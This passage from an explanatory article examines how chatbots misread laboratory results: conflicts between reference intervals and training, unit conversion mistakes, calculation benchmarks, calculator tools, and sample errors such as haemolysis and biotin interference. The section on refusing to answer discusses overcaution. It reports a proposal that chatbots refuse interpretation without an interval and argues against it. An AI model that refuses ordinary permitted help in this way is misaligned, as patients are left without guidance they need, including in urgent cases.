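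A model may not use the right interval even when it is printed on the report. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) defines a context-memory conflict as text in the prompt that contradicts what the model learned in training. *Task Matters* (2025) tested models on tasks where they should rely only on the supplied text, and every model did worse when the text contradicted its training. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, about 31 percentage points, when the contradiction was also implausible.

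None of these texts were laboratory reports, and a printed interval that differs slightly from the usual one is fairly plausible. Models did much better on real reports. When Ye and colleagues gave three models 100 blood counts with printed intervals, their reviewers recorded only one invented fact in the lists of abnormal results, the misread threshold from DeepSeek R1. But the study did not deliberately create conflicts. A direct test would be to change the printed interval and check whether the model's answer changes with it.

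Conflicts between a printed interval and the one a model has learned probably affect different analytes from those that did worst in Cologne. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models are least likely to follow the supplied text when they have learned a fact firmly, because it appeared often in training or always in the same form. A model is therefore more likely to override the printed interval for a familiar test such as sodium (135 to 145 mmol/L) than for free PSA. That would usually do little harm, since laboratories mostly agree on familiar tests, but it could matter if the laboratory had printed a special interval for pregnancy or for a child. Which source a model should use also depends on the prompt, since "based on this document" and "based on your own knowledge" call for different sources, but a patient who asks only "is this normal?" specifies neither.

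### When the interval is the wrong comparison

For some tests, the range of results in healthy people is the wrong standard for judging a patient's result. Many apparently healthy adults have enough LDL cholesterol to raise their risk of a heart attack, so an interval covering the central 95% of results from apparently healthy adults would include harmful values. Doctors instead use decision limits, which depend on the patient's risk. European guidelines recommend an LDL cholesterol below 1.4 mmol/L (55 mg/dL) for someone who has had a heart attack. If that person's result is 2.6 mmol/L and the laboratory prints "below 3.0" as its range, the report will not flag it. A model that answers "your cholesterol is normal" then falsely reassures a patient who may need stronger treatment.

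The same "high" flag on an HbA1c result can mean different things for different people. A result of 6.5% or more (48 mmol/mol) meets the usual limit for diagnosing diabetes, while a common treatment goal for adults who already have diabetes is below 7% (53 mmol/mol). In someone who hasn't been diagnosed, a result of 6.8% is probably the first sign of diabetes and needs confirming. Someone who has been treated for years and has the same result is meeting the usual goal. The laboratory flags both results as "high", so a model can't explain them correctly unless its input includes whether the person has been diagnosed.

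### Comparing a result with an earlier one

A person's results usually vary much less than those of a whole population, so an earlier result can be a better comparison than the reference interval. Suppose a man's creatinine rises from 62 to 94 µmol/L within a week. Both values are inside the interval of 60 to 110, so neither gets a flag. Yet this rise meets the usual definition of acute kidney injury, an increase of at least 50% within seven days.

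Small changes cause the opposite mistake. If his creatinine had gone from 100 to 112, the second result would have a flag and the trend would be upwards, and a model could easily describe this as declining kidney function. The reference change value is the smallest difference between two results that biological and measurement variation are unlikely to explain. As a percentage, it is:

reference change value = √2 × 1.96 × √(CVa² + CVi²)

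CVa, the analytical variation, is the spread in results when a laboratory measures the same sample repeatedly. CVi, the within-person variation, is the natural fluctuation in someone whose health is stable. Both are coefficients of variation. The formula includes √2 because both the earlier and later results vary, and 1.96 because about 95% of chance differences fall within 1.96 standard deviations.

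If creatinine has an analytical variation of 2% and a within-person variation of 4.5%, the combined variation is √(2² + 4.5²), or 4.92%. Multiplying this by 1.96 and √2 gives just under 14%. The man's 12% rise is smaller than that, so it may be noise.

The formula assumes that both results came from the same method and that the patient was stable at the start. It also gives false alarms at the same rate as a reference interval, so if a healthy person repeats 20 independent tests, there is again a 64% chance that at least one change will exceed its reference change value. A change below the threshold can still be real, especially if it continues in the next result. Laboratories make a related comparison, the delta check, mainly to catch mixed-up or faulty samples.

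A model can copy every number on a report correctly and still mistake noise for a trend, or a reference interval for a decision limit. Published tests have not yet established how often current models make either mistake. The first matters more now that Health in ChatGPT compares new results with old ones and Quest's chat feature reads up to five years of results.

### Giving the model the right interval

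The simplest remedy is to include the laboratory's own interval in the prompt. Epstein's results suggest that this would help a lot. He asked every question twice, once alone and once with the text of the relevant rule. After he set aside 15 questions that didn't suit the comparison, there were 791 cases in which a model got at least one of the two versions wrong. In 684 of these (86%), the model was wrong from memory and right with the rule. In another 81 it was wrong both times, and in 26 it was right from memory and wrong with the rule.

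Epstein supplied the exact clause that contained the answer, but a patient's report usually offers less help. If a portal prints the same range for everyone, copying that range into the prompt may give the model one that doesn't fit the patient. The prompt therefore needs the patient's age, sex and any pregnancy as well as the interval, plus the medical history for tests such as LDL cholesterol.

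Another remedy is to look up the interval in a trusted table. This can be done with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the closest matches to the prompt. Wang and colleagues built such a system from the "Normal Results" sections of MedlinePlus. For each question, it gave GPT-4 Turbo the two most similar entries. The system could also ask the patient multiple-choice questions to get missing facts, such as sex.

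| Correct ranges from GPT-4 Turbo | From memory | With MedlinePlus |
|---|---|---|
| Same range for everyone (82 questions) | 54% | 99% |
| Range depends on the patient or sample (130 questions) | 36% | 100% |
| All 212 questions | 42.9% | 99.5% |

Retrieval did improve the model's answers, but the 99.5% score mostly measures how accurately the model copied its source. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched MedlinePlus, which the model had just been given. When the model answered without retrieval, they accepted a match with any of several other references, and it still failed more than half the time. Neither score shows whether the range was right for the laboratory that tested the patient. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to let patients enter their own laboratory's intervals.

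A trusted table also has to be large. *LabQAR*, a dataset for testing models on this task, uses 550 ranges to cover 363 tests, because many ranges vary with the type of sample, sex, age or pregnancy.

Retrieval improved diagnosis much less. *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients* (Sarvari and Al-fagih, 2025) tested GPT-4o on the records of 1,000 hospital admissions, with and without reference ranges from the American Board of Internal Medicine. With the ranges, the share of diagnoses it found rose only from 91.7% to 92.5%. GPT-4.1 marked the answers, and the improvement was statistically significant only when GPT-4.1 also had the ranges.

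One reason may be that the software retrieved only 10 of the document's 32 sections for each patient, so the relevant range could be missing. But even with retrieval, GPT-4o overlooked many disorders of osmolality (the concentration of dissolved particles in the blood). It found 163 of 228 with retrieval and 146 of 226 without. Knowing the normal range is only a small part of the task when a patient has a dozen illnesses.

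A table of general reference intervals can also conflict with the report. If the laboratory's upper limit for an enzyme is 55 and the table's is 40, a result of 50 is normal by the laboratory's limit but high by the table's. A sensible system would use the report's interval when there is one, and otherwise use the table and tell the patient that the range is general.

### Refusing to answer, or answering only professionals

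Meyer and colleagues propose that developers train chatbots to refuse to interpret a result when the user hasn't supplied a reference interval. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that the chatbot instead ask the user for the missing interval.

The older models sometimes referred users to the laboratory's own range without being told to. When asked about angiotensin-converting enzyme, ChatGPT once replied that the limits vary with the method and laboratory, and advised checking the range from the laboratory that did the test. This was a good answer, but the researchers excluded it from the analysis, along with malformed answers, because it did not fit the format they had requested.

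Current models seldom decline to answer. Epstein's answer form let them decline, but only two of the 28 did so on more than a tenth of the questions. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined most often, on 20.4% of the questions, and still answered 24.8% incorrectly, so a model that declines often may still answer questions it should decline.

Strictly refusing to interpret results without a reference interval would also be dangerous in some cases. Someone who types "my potassium is 7.5 mmol/L" without an interval needs urgent advice, because every laboratory would treat that as a critical value. Asking for the interval is better than refusing, as long as the chatbot gives urgent advice first when a result would be dangerous by every laboratory's standard.

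Meyer and colleagues would restrict chatbots to healthcare professionals, who can write better prompts and judge the answers. They call it "imperative to discourage patients" from using chatbots to interpret their own results. Their concern is reasonable, since patients often leave out the reference interval and may not notice a wrong one.

But their experiment doesn't support such a broad restriction. It tested old models' recall by deliberately leaving the interval out of the prompt, whereas most patients have a report with the interval printed on it. It also didn't compare professionals with patients, or patients who use a chatbot with patients who don't. Many Americans now see their results before a clinician has explained them, so someone who gives up the chatbot may have only a flagged result and a search engine to rely on. The physicians who reviewed LLMonFHIR thought it was effective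 at explaining medical data in language patients can understand, despite its overreactions to marginal values.

The Cologne results better support the narrower proposal that a chatbot should ask for a missing reference interval before calling a result normal or abnormal. Asking matters most for poorly standardised tests such as tumour markers, where the answers varied most and a wrong answer could lead a patient to fear cancer or dismiss it.

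## How do unit and arithmetic mistakes arise?

A result can only be compared with a reference interval in the same unit. A model that confuses two units, or makes an arithmetic mistake when calculating one value from others, can put a correctly measured result on the wrong side of a correct limit. These mistakes are most dangerous when the resulting number looks ordinary.

### Why one analyte has several units

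Laboratories can report the amount of a substance by weight or by number of molecules. American laboratories mostly use weight, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL; a decilitre is a tenth of a litre). Laboratories in Britain, Canada, Australia and some other countries mostly use the number of molecules, in millimoles per litre (mmol/L). A mole is a fixed number of molecules, about 6 × 10²³.

Converting between the two requires the weight of the molecule. A substance's molar mass is the weight of one mole in grams, which is also the weight of one millimole in milligrams. The conversion is:

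mg/dL = mmol/L × molar mass ÷ 10

The division by 10 converts an amount per litre to an amount per decilitre. Cholesterol has a molar mass of 386.7, so its factor is 38.67. Triglycerides, a family of fats, average 885.7, so theirs is 88.57. Glucose is much lighter, so its factor is 18.02. Laboratories report creatinine in micromoles (thousandths of a millimole) per litre, and the usual rule is to divide µmol/L by 88.4 to get mg/dL. That divisor is easy to confuse with the triglyceride multiplier, 88.57.

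Sometimes two results with the same unit measure different things. American laboratories usually report only the nitrogen in urea, a waste product that the kidneys remove, while many others report the whole molecule. A urea of 5.0 mmol/L is 30 mg/dL of urea but 14 mg/dL of urea nitrogen. The reference interval for urea nitrogen is about 7 to 20 mg/dL, so a model that copies "30 mg/dL" correctly but takes it for urea nitrogen will mistake a normal result for a sign of a kidney problem.

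### Wrong numbers that look right

Suppose a patient has triglycerides of 2.0 mmol/L and asks a chatbot to convert the result to American units. The correct answer is 2.0 × 88.57, or 177 mg/dL, which is above the usual limit of 150. If the model uses the conversion factor for cholesterol instead, it gets 2.0 × 38.67, or 77 mg/dL, which makes a raised result look normal. Cholesterol and triglycerides usually appear together on a report, so their conversion factors are easy to confuse.

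A model might misread a creatinine of 134 µmol/L as 134 mg/dL. The true value is 1.5 mg/dL, which is slightly raised. A value of 134 mg/dL is over a hundred times the upper reference limit and higher than any patient has ever had, so a clinician or a simple plausibility limit would catch the error immediately.

Vitamin D results are easy to misread because some laboratories report them in nmol/L and others in ng/mL, and 1 ng/mL is about 2.5 nmol/L. Guidelines commonly treat a level below 30 nmol/L (12 ng/mL) as deficient and 50 nmol/L (20 ng/mL) as enough for most people. A result of 28 therefore indicates deficiency if the unit is nmol/L but is enough for most people if the unit is ng/mL.

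D-dimer is a fragment that the body releases when it breaks down a blood clot, and doctors use a low result to help rule out a clot in the leg or lung. Manufacturers calibrate the test in one of two systems. D-dimer units (DDU) give the weight of the fragment, while fibrinogen equivalent units (FEU) give the weight of the protein it came from, which is about twice as much. A common limit is 500 ng/mL in FEU, or roughly 250 ng/mL in DDU. A result of 400 ng/mL in DDU is too high to rule out a clot, but a model that compares it with 500 will call it reassuring. Both systems can use ng/mL, so if the patient leaves out "DDU", the units don't show which limit applies.

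Whether anyone notices a unit mistake depends on how large it is compared with the normal variation between patients. Confusing creatinine units changes the result by a factor of 88. The mistakes with triglycerides, vitamin D and D-dimer change results by a factor of only 2 to 2.5, which is often less than the difference between patients.

A model may not notice a unit or arithmetic mistake. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted errors in models' step-by-step reasoning. Mathematical errors often prompted a model to check its work, but unit errors frequently carried through to the final answer without comment. GPT-4o mini, an older small model, built on a planted unit error, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large were largely unaffected. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) found that models also do worse on factual questions when the prompt uses a measurement system other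 than their default, though step-by-step reasoning helps. Nobody seems to have counted how often current models choose the wrong conversion factor for a patient's laboratory report.

### Six steps at which a calculation can fail

Some figures on a report are calculations from other results. Many laboratories estimate LDL cholesterol with the Friedewald formula, which in mg/dL is:

LDL = total cholesterol − HDL cholesterol − triglycerides ÷ 5

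Suppose the patient with triglycerides of 2.0 mmol/L has a total cholesterol of 4.6 mmol/L and an HDL of 1.2 mmol/L, and a doctor has set an LDL goal of below 100 mg/dL. In mg/dL, the LDL is 177.9 − 46.4 − 35.4 = 96.1, so the patient has met the goal.

A model can start with the wrong formula. The Friedewald formula isn't valid when triglycerides are 400 mg/dL or higher, and it divides triglycerides by 5 for values in mg/dL but by about 2.2 for values in mmol/L. The model can then extract the wrong value, such as last year's triglycerides from the next column. When converting units, it could apply cholesterol's conversion factor to triglycerides, which would give 77 mg/dL for triglycerides and 116 mg/dL for LDL. This mistake would falsely reassure the patient about triglycerides and falsely alarm them about LDL.

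The arithmetic can also go wrong, particularly when a formula has powers or logarithms. One widely used estimate of kidney function multiplies by 0.9938 to the power of the patient's age. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) reports that for an age of 53, a model without tools got 0.7246 instead of 0.7192. This error is less than 1%, but small errors can add up over several steps. Rounding also matters near a limit, because an LDL of 99.6 meets a goal of "below 100" but no longer does once it is rounded to 100.

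Models also make mistakes in the last step, which is comparing the answer with the limit. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on the vital signs of real patients, with up to 50 sets of readings each. GPT-5 found every value it had to look up and got 97% of calculations right, but it got only 87% of comparisons right, such as finding the first time a patient's blood pressure fell below a limit. When the same readings appeared in the wording of real clinical notes, its score for comparisons fell to 72%.

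These comparisons required a search through a long series, so GPT-5 would probably do much better with one potassium result and one limit. The longer search is closer to what a chatbot has to do with five years of results. In another test, models counted the readings that met a condition. Abbreviations and missing units caused most of the additional errors, while punctuation had little effect. Patients who type in their own results often use abbreviations and leave out units.

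Extra medical training didn't reliably help. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's small Gemma 3 model, got 71% of the calculations right, compared with 79% for the original.

### Marking the working as well as the answer

The best-known test of medical calculation is *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Each question contains a patient note and asks for a value from one of 55 clinical calculators, such as those for kidney function, corrected calcium and stroke risk. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, describes the current version as having 1,100 questions, 20 for each calculator. Some calculators use an equation, while others add up points for criteria that the patient meets. For equations, an answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference value.

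For some analytes, a 5% tolerance is far too generous. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient whose very high glucose had lowered the measured sodium. The model was asked to correct the sodium using a particular formula, which gives 137.2 mmol/L, but it used the wrong formula and got 135.4. The benchmark accepted this answer, and would have accepted anything from 130.4, which is clearly low, to 144.1, which is near the top of the reference interval.

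Wang, Xia and colleagues used another model to separately mark the formula, the values taken from the note, the arithmetic and the final answer. They counted an answer as correct only if all four were right. They also removed 108 faulty questions and reduced the allowed error from 5% to little more than rounding differences.

GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Some of that drop may come from the tighter tolerance, but the result suggests that many of the answers previously marked correct came from faulty working. The marking was reasonably reliable. On a sample of 46 questions, the marking model agreed with medical experts on 78% to 98% of judgements, depending on the step, and the experts agreed with each other on 85% to 96%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so neither score describes current models, but the gap suggests that any benchmark that checks only the final number may miss faulty working.

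The researchers also sorted errors by type. The most detailed results are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, which they tested with and without two aids, the correct formula and the ability to run code.

| Number of errors | No help | Code only | Formula only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 757 | 776 | 211 | 170 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 91 | 318 | 74 |
| Wrong value extracted | 301 | 416 | 213 | 237 |
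| Unit conversion | 204 | 181 | 107 | 83 |

When models worked without help, 204 of their 2,460 errors (8%) were in unit conversion. The true share of unit mistakes is probably higher, because the category for wrongly extracted values also includes reading µmol/L as mg/dL.

Letting the model run code removed most of the arithmetic errors but only about a tenth of the unit errors, because code multiplies correctly by whatever conversion factor the model has written, even if that factor belongs to another molecule. Supplying the formula cut unit errors by almost half, presumably because a formula shows which units to use. Neither code nor the formula reduced extraction errors much, and the model extracted more wrong values when it had only code.

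### A test on 200 blood gases

An arterial blood gas test measures the acidity of the blood, along with carbon dioxide, which the lungs remove, and bicarbonate, which the kidneys regulate. Interpreting it takes several small calculations in a row. In metabolic acidosis, for example, bicarbonate is low and the patient breathes harder to remove carbon dioxide. The expected carbon dioxide pressure in mmHg is:

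1.5 × bicarbonate + 8, give or take 2

With a bicarbonate of 12 mmol/L, the expected carbon dioxide pressure in metabolic acidosis is 24 to 28 mmHg. If the measured value is 36 mmHg, the patient isn't breathing out enough carbon dioxide to compensate and so has a second disorder, respiratory acidosis.

*Human-in-the-Loop Performance of LLM-Assisted Arterial Blood Gas Interpretation* (Ayala-De la Cruz, Arenas-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) used 200 real arterial blood gas results from a hospital in Monterrey, Mexico, with 40 in each of five groups: metabolic acidosis, respiratory acidosis, metabolic alkalosis, respiratory alkalosis and no disorder. In 74 cases, the patient had two disorders at once.

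Three medical students each worked with one chatbot, either ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Microsoft's Copilot (GPT-4) or Gemini (mostly version 1.5 Flash). At first, the chatbot did the calculations and interpreted the results. In a later, supervised round, the chatbot named the main disorder and then only did the calculations, while the student interpreted the numbers. If a calculated change went in an impossible direction, the student could point this out and ask again.

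The table shows agreement with two pathologists as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Agreement (kappa) | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main disorder, chatbot interprets | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| All disorders, chatbot interprets | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| All disorders, student interprets | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

In the supervised round, every chatbot was at least 83% accurate on every measure. Calculation errors were rare even in these older models. The researchers attribute only two errors to formulas, both made by Copilot. It applied a formula for long-standing disorders to a recent one, and it got a plus or minus sign wrong, which moved bicarbonate in the wrong direction. The chatbots had much more trouble interpreting correct numbers.

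The improvement from supervision is probably real but smaller than it looks. The students used the same written cut-offs as the pathologists, which alone would raise agreement, and they had already gone through the cases once. The cases were also fairly easy. The researchers excluded patients with low albumin, a blood protein, because in pilot tests the chatbots had attributed the low level to liver disease and suggested a respiratory disorder that the other results didn't support. They also left the reference intervals for sodium and chloride out of the prompt because the chatbots overinterpreted slight deviations.

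### Coded units and test codes

Hospitals can prevent some unit mistakes by sending the model coded data instead of a printed report. The Unified Code for Units of Measure (UCUM) gives every unit one exact spelling that software can read, so "mcg/L" and "µg/L" are coded the same way. Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) provides standard codes for tests, with separate codes for triglycerides by weight and by number of molecules, for urea and urea nitrogen, and for D-dimer in FEU and in DDU.

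Both the unit code and the test code are necessary. UCUM can convert mg/dL to g/L, but not to mmol/L, because that conversion depends on the molecule, which a unit code doesn't identify. UCUM also treats anything in curly brackets as a comment, so software that checks only the unit will treat "ng/mL{FEU}" and "ng/mL{DDU}" as identical, and only the test code distinguishes them reliably.

Codes help only if the laboratory assigns the right one and the software that feeds the model passes it on. They rarely appear on the report a patient sees. Someone who types "D-dimer 400" into a chatbot has left out both the unit and the code.

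### Conversion by ordinary code

Given the test and the unit, ordinary code can convert a result with a table lookup and one multiplication, and it does so the same way every time. Developers can check the whole table once, before any patient uses it.

Calculators also need to be checked for mistakes. Krohn-Grimberghe audited the calculators that produce MedCalc-Bench's reference answers and found more than 20 errors. A calculator for insulin resistance multiplied where it should have divided. Another, for the severity of liver disease, used a molar mass of 548.66 for bilirubin instead of 584.66, apparently because someone had swapped two digits. That changes a converted bilirubin value by about 6%, which is hard to spot but enough to move some patients into a different severity class.

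Ordinary code can't always supply a missing unit. It could safely infer that a creatinine of 134 is in µmol/L, but a vitamin D of 28 could be in ng/mL or nmol/L. In that case, the chatbot should ask which unit the report uses.

### Calculators that the model can call

A developer can also give the model a set of tested calculators. The model selects one and enters the values from the report, and the calculator returns the answer. In *MeNTi* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025), one calculator can call another, so a unit converter can run before the main formula.

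Goodell, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations*, found that ChatGPT alone was wrong in a third of 212 trials. They then compared several kinds of help, and calculators built for each task worked better than looking up information or letting the model write its own code. These calculators cut wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for a GPT-based system and from 88% to 16% for one based on Llama, according to the review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (2026).

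*Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, September 2026) shows why that difference matters for safety. The researchers wrote 22 calculators by hand, covering 440 of MedCalc-Bench's questions, and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 (2024) had to find the values in each patient note.

| 440 questions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
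|---|---|---|---|
| Model recalls the formula and writes code | 57.5% | 41.2% | 1.2% |
| Model passes values to a handwritten calculator | 97.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

Few failures remained with the handwritten calculators, and most were missing answers, which are much safer than wrong numbers. But the calculators could not answer the other 660 questions.

Ocampo Osorio and colleagues also had the model write code after giving it both the formula and the correct values. It answered 90.5% of all 1,100 questions correctly. In a sample of 60 wrong answers that needed close reading, 32 involved wrong values or units. Sometimes the model converted a number that was already in the right unit. The benchmark uses American conventions throughout, and the researchers warn that the model would have more chances to make this mistake with notes in mmol/L.

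Developers can have a stronger model write the calculators in advance instead of writing each one by hand. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (October 2026) had GPT-5.5 write all 55 calculators and used a small model, Qwen3-8B, to extract the values from patient notes. This system scored 86.7%, compared with 69.5% when the small model did everything itself. It did best on laboratory tests and physical measurements, where the note usually states the values. Zhong and colleagues also cite a score of 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a Python interpreter.

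Of the system's 146 wrong answers, 80 came from a wrongly extracted value and 66 from the calculator or the form of its answer. In one case, the small model correctly extracted a dose of hydrocortisone, a steroid. But the calculator searched for "cortisone" first, found it inside "hydrocortisone", and converted the dose as if it were cortisone. It returned 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg, another wrong answer that looks plausible. The researchers had tested each calculator on eight examples, but these didn't cover every branch of the code.

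Reasoning models may be capable of higher scores. Krohn-Grimberghe raised the score of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, from 51.9% to 81.5% by giving it the formula for each question, and then to 82.0% with more detailed instructions. GPT-5.2, set to its highest reasoning effort and given search and other tools, solved 140 of the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong. If GPT-5.2 would also have solved all the questions GLM-4.6V got right, its overall score would be between 95% and 97%, depending on how many of the 58 remaining failures were due to problems with the benchmark. Krohn-Grimberghe judged 29 of the 58 to be likely mistakes by the model.

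A calculator can also apply an outdated formula correctly. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues found concerns with 16 of the 55 formulas, four of which newer guidelines have replaced. One of the 16 adjusts calcium for low albumin. In a study they cite of 22,658 patients in Alberta, the adjusted value put patients in the right category (low, normal or high) 63.0% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the unadjusted value. A model that performs this adjustment perfectly may give a worse answer than one that uses the unadjusted value.

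A calculator can't correct a wrong input. If a patient's vitamin D is 28 nmol/L but the model enters 28 ng/mL, the calculator will use a value two and a half times the patient's actual level. The software can reduce this risk by requiring a unit with every number, rejecting units that don't fit the test, and showing the patient the values it used. The patient can then compare those values with the lab report, though this won't reveal an error in the report itself.

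## Can a model tell when the result itself is wrong?

A laboratory can measure a sample accurately and report the correct value and unit, but the result still may not reflect the patient's condition. The blood may have changed before it was analysed, something in it may have interfered with the test, or it may have come from someone else. A model that reads such a report correctly can still explain a disease the patient doesn't have or miss one they do. *When Numbers Lie* describes how a sampling error gave a patient a falsely low haemoglobin result, which led to unnecessary interventions.

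Laboratory specialists catch these errors through clues, but many of the clues never reach the patient's copy of the report.

### Potassium from burst red cells

Red blood cells hold more than twenty times as much potassium as the fluid around them, so a small share of burst cells can raise the potassium result. The haemolysis index, the analyser's estimate of how much haemoglobin has escaped into the fluid, can indicate that this has happened. In the invented report, the index appeared only as the laboratory's comment, so a model would have this information only if the patient copied the comment too.

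*Hyperkalemia or Not?* (Stephan, Riede and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,440 emergency patients in Basel whose first potassium result was at least 5.0 mmol/L and whose doctors ordered a second test the same day. In 864 patients (35%), the second result was normal. The median first result was 5.4 mmol/L in both these patients and those whose potassium stayed high, so the size of the first result usually didn't help tell them apart. Of the 864 misleading samples, 597 showed haemolysis and 267 did not.

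The 35% may be too high for potassium results overall, because doctors probably repeated the ones they doubted, and some patients' potassium may really have fallen between the two samples. Even so, 65% of these patients still had high potassium on the second test, and a model that always blamed burst cells would have falsely reassured them. Stephan and colleagues don't report how many of the lasting high results also came from haemolysed samples, so their data can't show how much a haemolysis comment should lower concern. The sensible advice is to repeat the test promptly, and urgently if the result is near the critical value.

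Sometimes the data contain no sign that a result is wrong. Blood gas analysers, which hospital wards use for quick results, cannot detect haemolysis, according to *POCT errors can lead to false potassium results*. Haemolysis can also raise a low potassium result into the reference interval, so it isn't flagged.

White blood cells can release potassium too. Cao (2024), in *Manual flagging failed to identify pseudohyperkalemia in acute myeloid leukemia*, describes a man with leukaemia whose potassium was high and then even higher on a repeat test. Doctors gave him drugs to lower it before they realised that the result was false. The clue was his extremely high white cell count. The laboratory's manual system for flagging such counts had failed, and the diagnosis was made because the clinicians themselves became suspicious. A model could also have flagged the potassium result as suspect if it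 had been given the blood count. Treating a falsely high result can push a normal potassium dangerously low, according to *Severe Hyperkalemia With a Normal Electrocardiogram*.

### Potassium from the wrong tube

Tubes for blood counts contain potassium EDTA, a chemical that stops blood clotting by binding calcium. If some gets into the chemistry tube, for instance on the tip of a syringe, measured potassium rises and measured calcium falls. EDTA also binds magnesium and zinc. The enzyme alkaline phosphatase needs zinc to work, so its result may also drop, according to *Pathophysiology and causes of hyperkalemia*.

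Here a model can detect the error from the combination of results, if the laboratory measured more than potassium. Suppose the 58-year-old man had a potassium of 8.5 mmol/L and a calcium of 1.1 mmol/L, about half the usual lower limit. Someone who really had both would probably be critically ill. Kidney failure also raises potassium and lowers calcium, so a model could easily attribute the results to disease, but this man's normal creatinine is evidence against kidney failure. A good answer would mention possible contamination of the sample and recommend an urgent repeat test, because a true potassium of 8.5 could kill him.

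Smaller amounts of EDTA can raise potassium by a few tenths of a unit while calcium stays within its reference interval. Neither a model nor a specialist could then detect the contamination from the report, because only a direct measurement of EDTA can reveal it. Observational studies have estimated the prevalence of EDTA contamination at from 3% to 25%, according to *Order of draw of blood samples affect potassium results without K-EDTA contamination*, though some such studies examined only samples with high potassium.

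### Biotin in a thyroid test

Many hormone tests are immunoassays, which use antibodies to catch the substance they measure. Manufacturers often use biotin, a B vitamin, to attach the antibodies to a surface. If the patient's blood contains a lot of biotin, that biotin takes up the places where the antibodies should attach, and the test produces the wrong signal.

The direction of the error depends on the design of the test. In tests for large molecules such as TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, a weaker signal means less hormone, so the result is falsely low. In tests for the small thyroid hormones T4 and T3, a weaker signal means more hormone, so the results are falsely high. Low TSH with high T4 and T3 is also the normal pattern of an overactive thyroid, so a model given only these three results has no evidence that they are wrong.

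A patient's supplement use can be a clue that a test result is wrong. Biotin supplements of 5 mg or more can interfere with tests, according to guidance from the Academy of Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine, but multivitamins with up to 1 mg have not caused reported interference. *Biotin Interference in Thyroid Function Tests* (Rußwurm, Wild and Göbel, 2025) describes a 40-year-old woman on dialysis who had been taking 10 mg of biotin a day for hair loss. Her free T4 was 61 pmol/L, roughly three times the usual upper limit, yet she had no symptoms of an overactive thyroid. Her TSH was slightly raised, although so much thyroid hormone should have suppressed it almost completely.

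A model could have detected that contradiction. In the more typical case, it would need a list of the supplements the patient takes, and the test method would also help, since some immunoassays don't use biotin. Reports rarely include either. Patients may not mention supplements unless asked, because many don't think of a hair supplement as a medicine.

### Blood from another patient

When someone labels a tube with the wrong name, every number on the report can be accurate and plausible. The best clue is an earlier result for the named patient. Rosa, Bolton-Maggs and Molloy describe a British near miss in which a midwife registered a pregnant woman under the hospital number of another patient with the same first name, surname and year of birth. The midwife noticed that the full date of birth didn't match, assumed it was a clerical error and changed the record. The laboratory discovered the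 mistake only because the woman's blood group differed from the one on file.

Staff catch most labelling errors before a result is released, when they compare the tube with the request form. About 15% of mislabelled samples lead to a released result, according to AHRQ PSNet, an American patient safety website. The true share may be higher, since undiscovered mix-ups can't be counted.

Most analytes are weaker evidence of whose sample it is than a blood group, because they change over time. The creatinine rise from 62 to 94 µmol/L within a week could mean acute kidney injury, or the second sample could have come from another patient. Several analytes together give stronger evidence. In *Identifying mislabelled samples*, a neural network distinguished mislabelled from correctly labelled samples with 92.1% accuracy, a simple decision tree with 86.5%, and laboratory staff with 77.8%.

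These were small specialised programs, not language models, and their accuracy is less impressive in routine use because mix-ups are rare. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad cite a mainly paediatric evaluation in which between 1% and 75% of alerts would be real mix-ups, depending on the alarm threshold and the type of blood count. A chatbot that suggested a mix-up after every surprising change would therefore mostly cause confusion, but if it never suggested one, it would explain another person's illness to the patient whenever a mix-up did occur.

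Chatbots with access to years of a patient's results now have the evidence they would need to suspect that a blood sample came from someone else. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether they use it for this.

### 285 errors planted in virus reports

The largest experiment on finding errors in laboratory reports tested an easier task than recognizing a wrong result. In a 2025 study, researchers at a Chinese hospital planted 285 errors of four kinds in 86 reports of tests for seven respiratory viruses and other pathogens. They then asked GPT-4o, o1, o1 mini, three senior laboratory scientists and three interns to find the errors.

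| Planted error | Average detection rate, three GPT models |
|---|---|
| Same person listed as tester and reviewer | 91.7% |
| Times in the wrong order | 91.6% |
| Missing information | 88.9% |
| Result entered in the wrong format | 51.9% |

The models read the reports much faster than the staff and compared well with them on three of the four kinds of error, but they missed almost half of the format errors. Their overall judgements agreed more closely with those of the senior scientists (kappa 0.78 to 0.84) than with those of the interns (0.63 to 0.70). Repeated runs of the same model also agreed closely (kappa of at least 0.91). All three models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better, perhaps especially on format errors.

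However, all four kinds of error are visible in the text of the report. A model can find a missing field or an impossible order of times by checking the text against a rule. If a nurse had swabbed the wrong patient and staff had then filled in the form correctly, the text would have contained no error for the model to find. The study is good evidence that models can proofread reports, but it provides little evidence about whether they can recognise a bad sample.

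### Contaminated and impossible results

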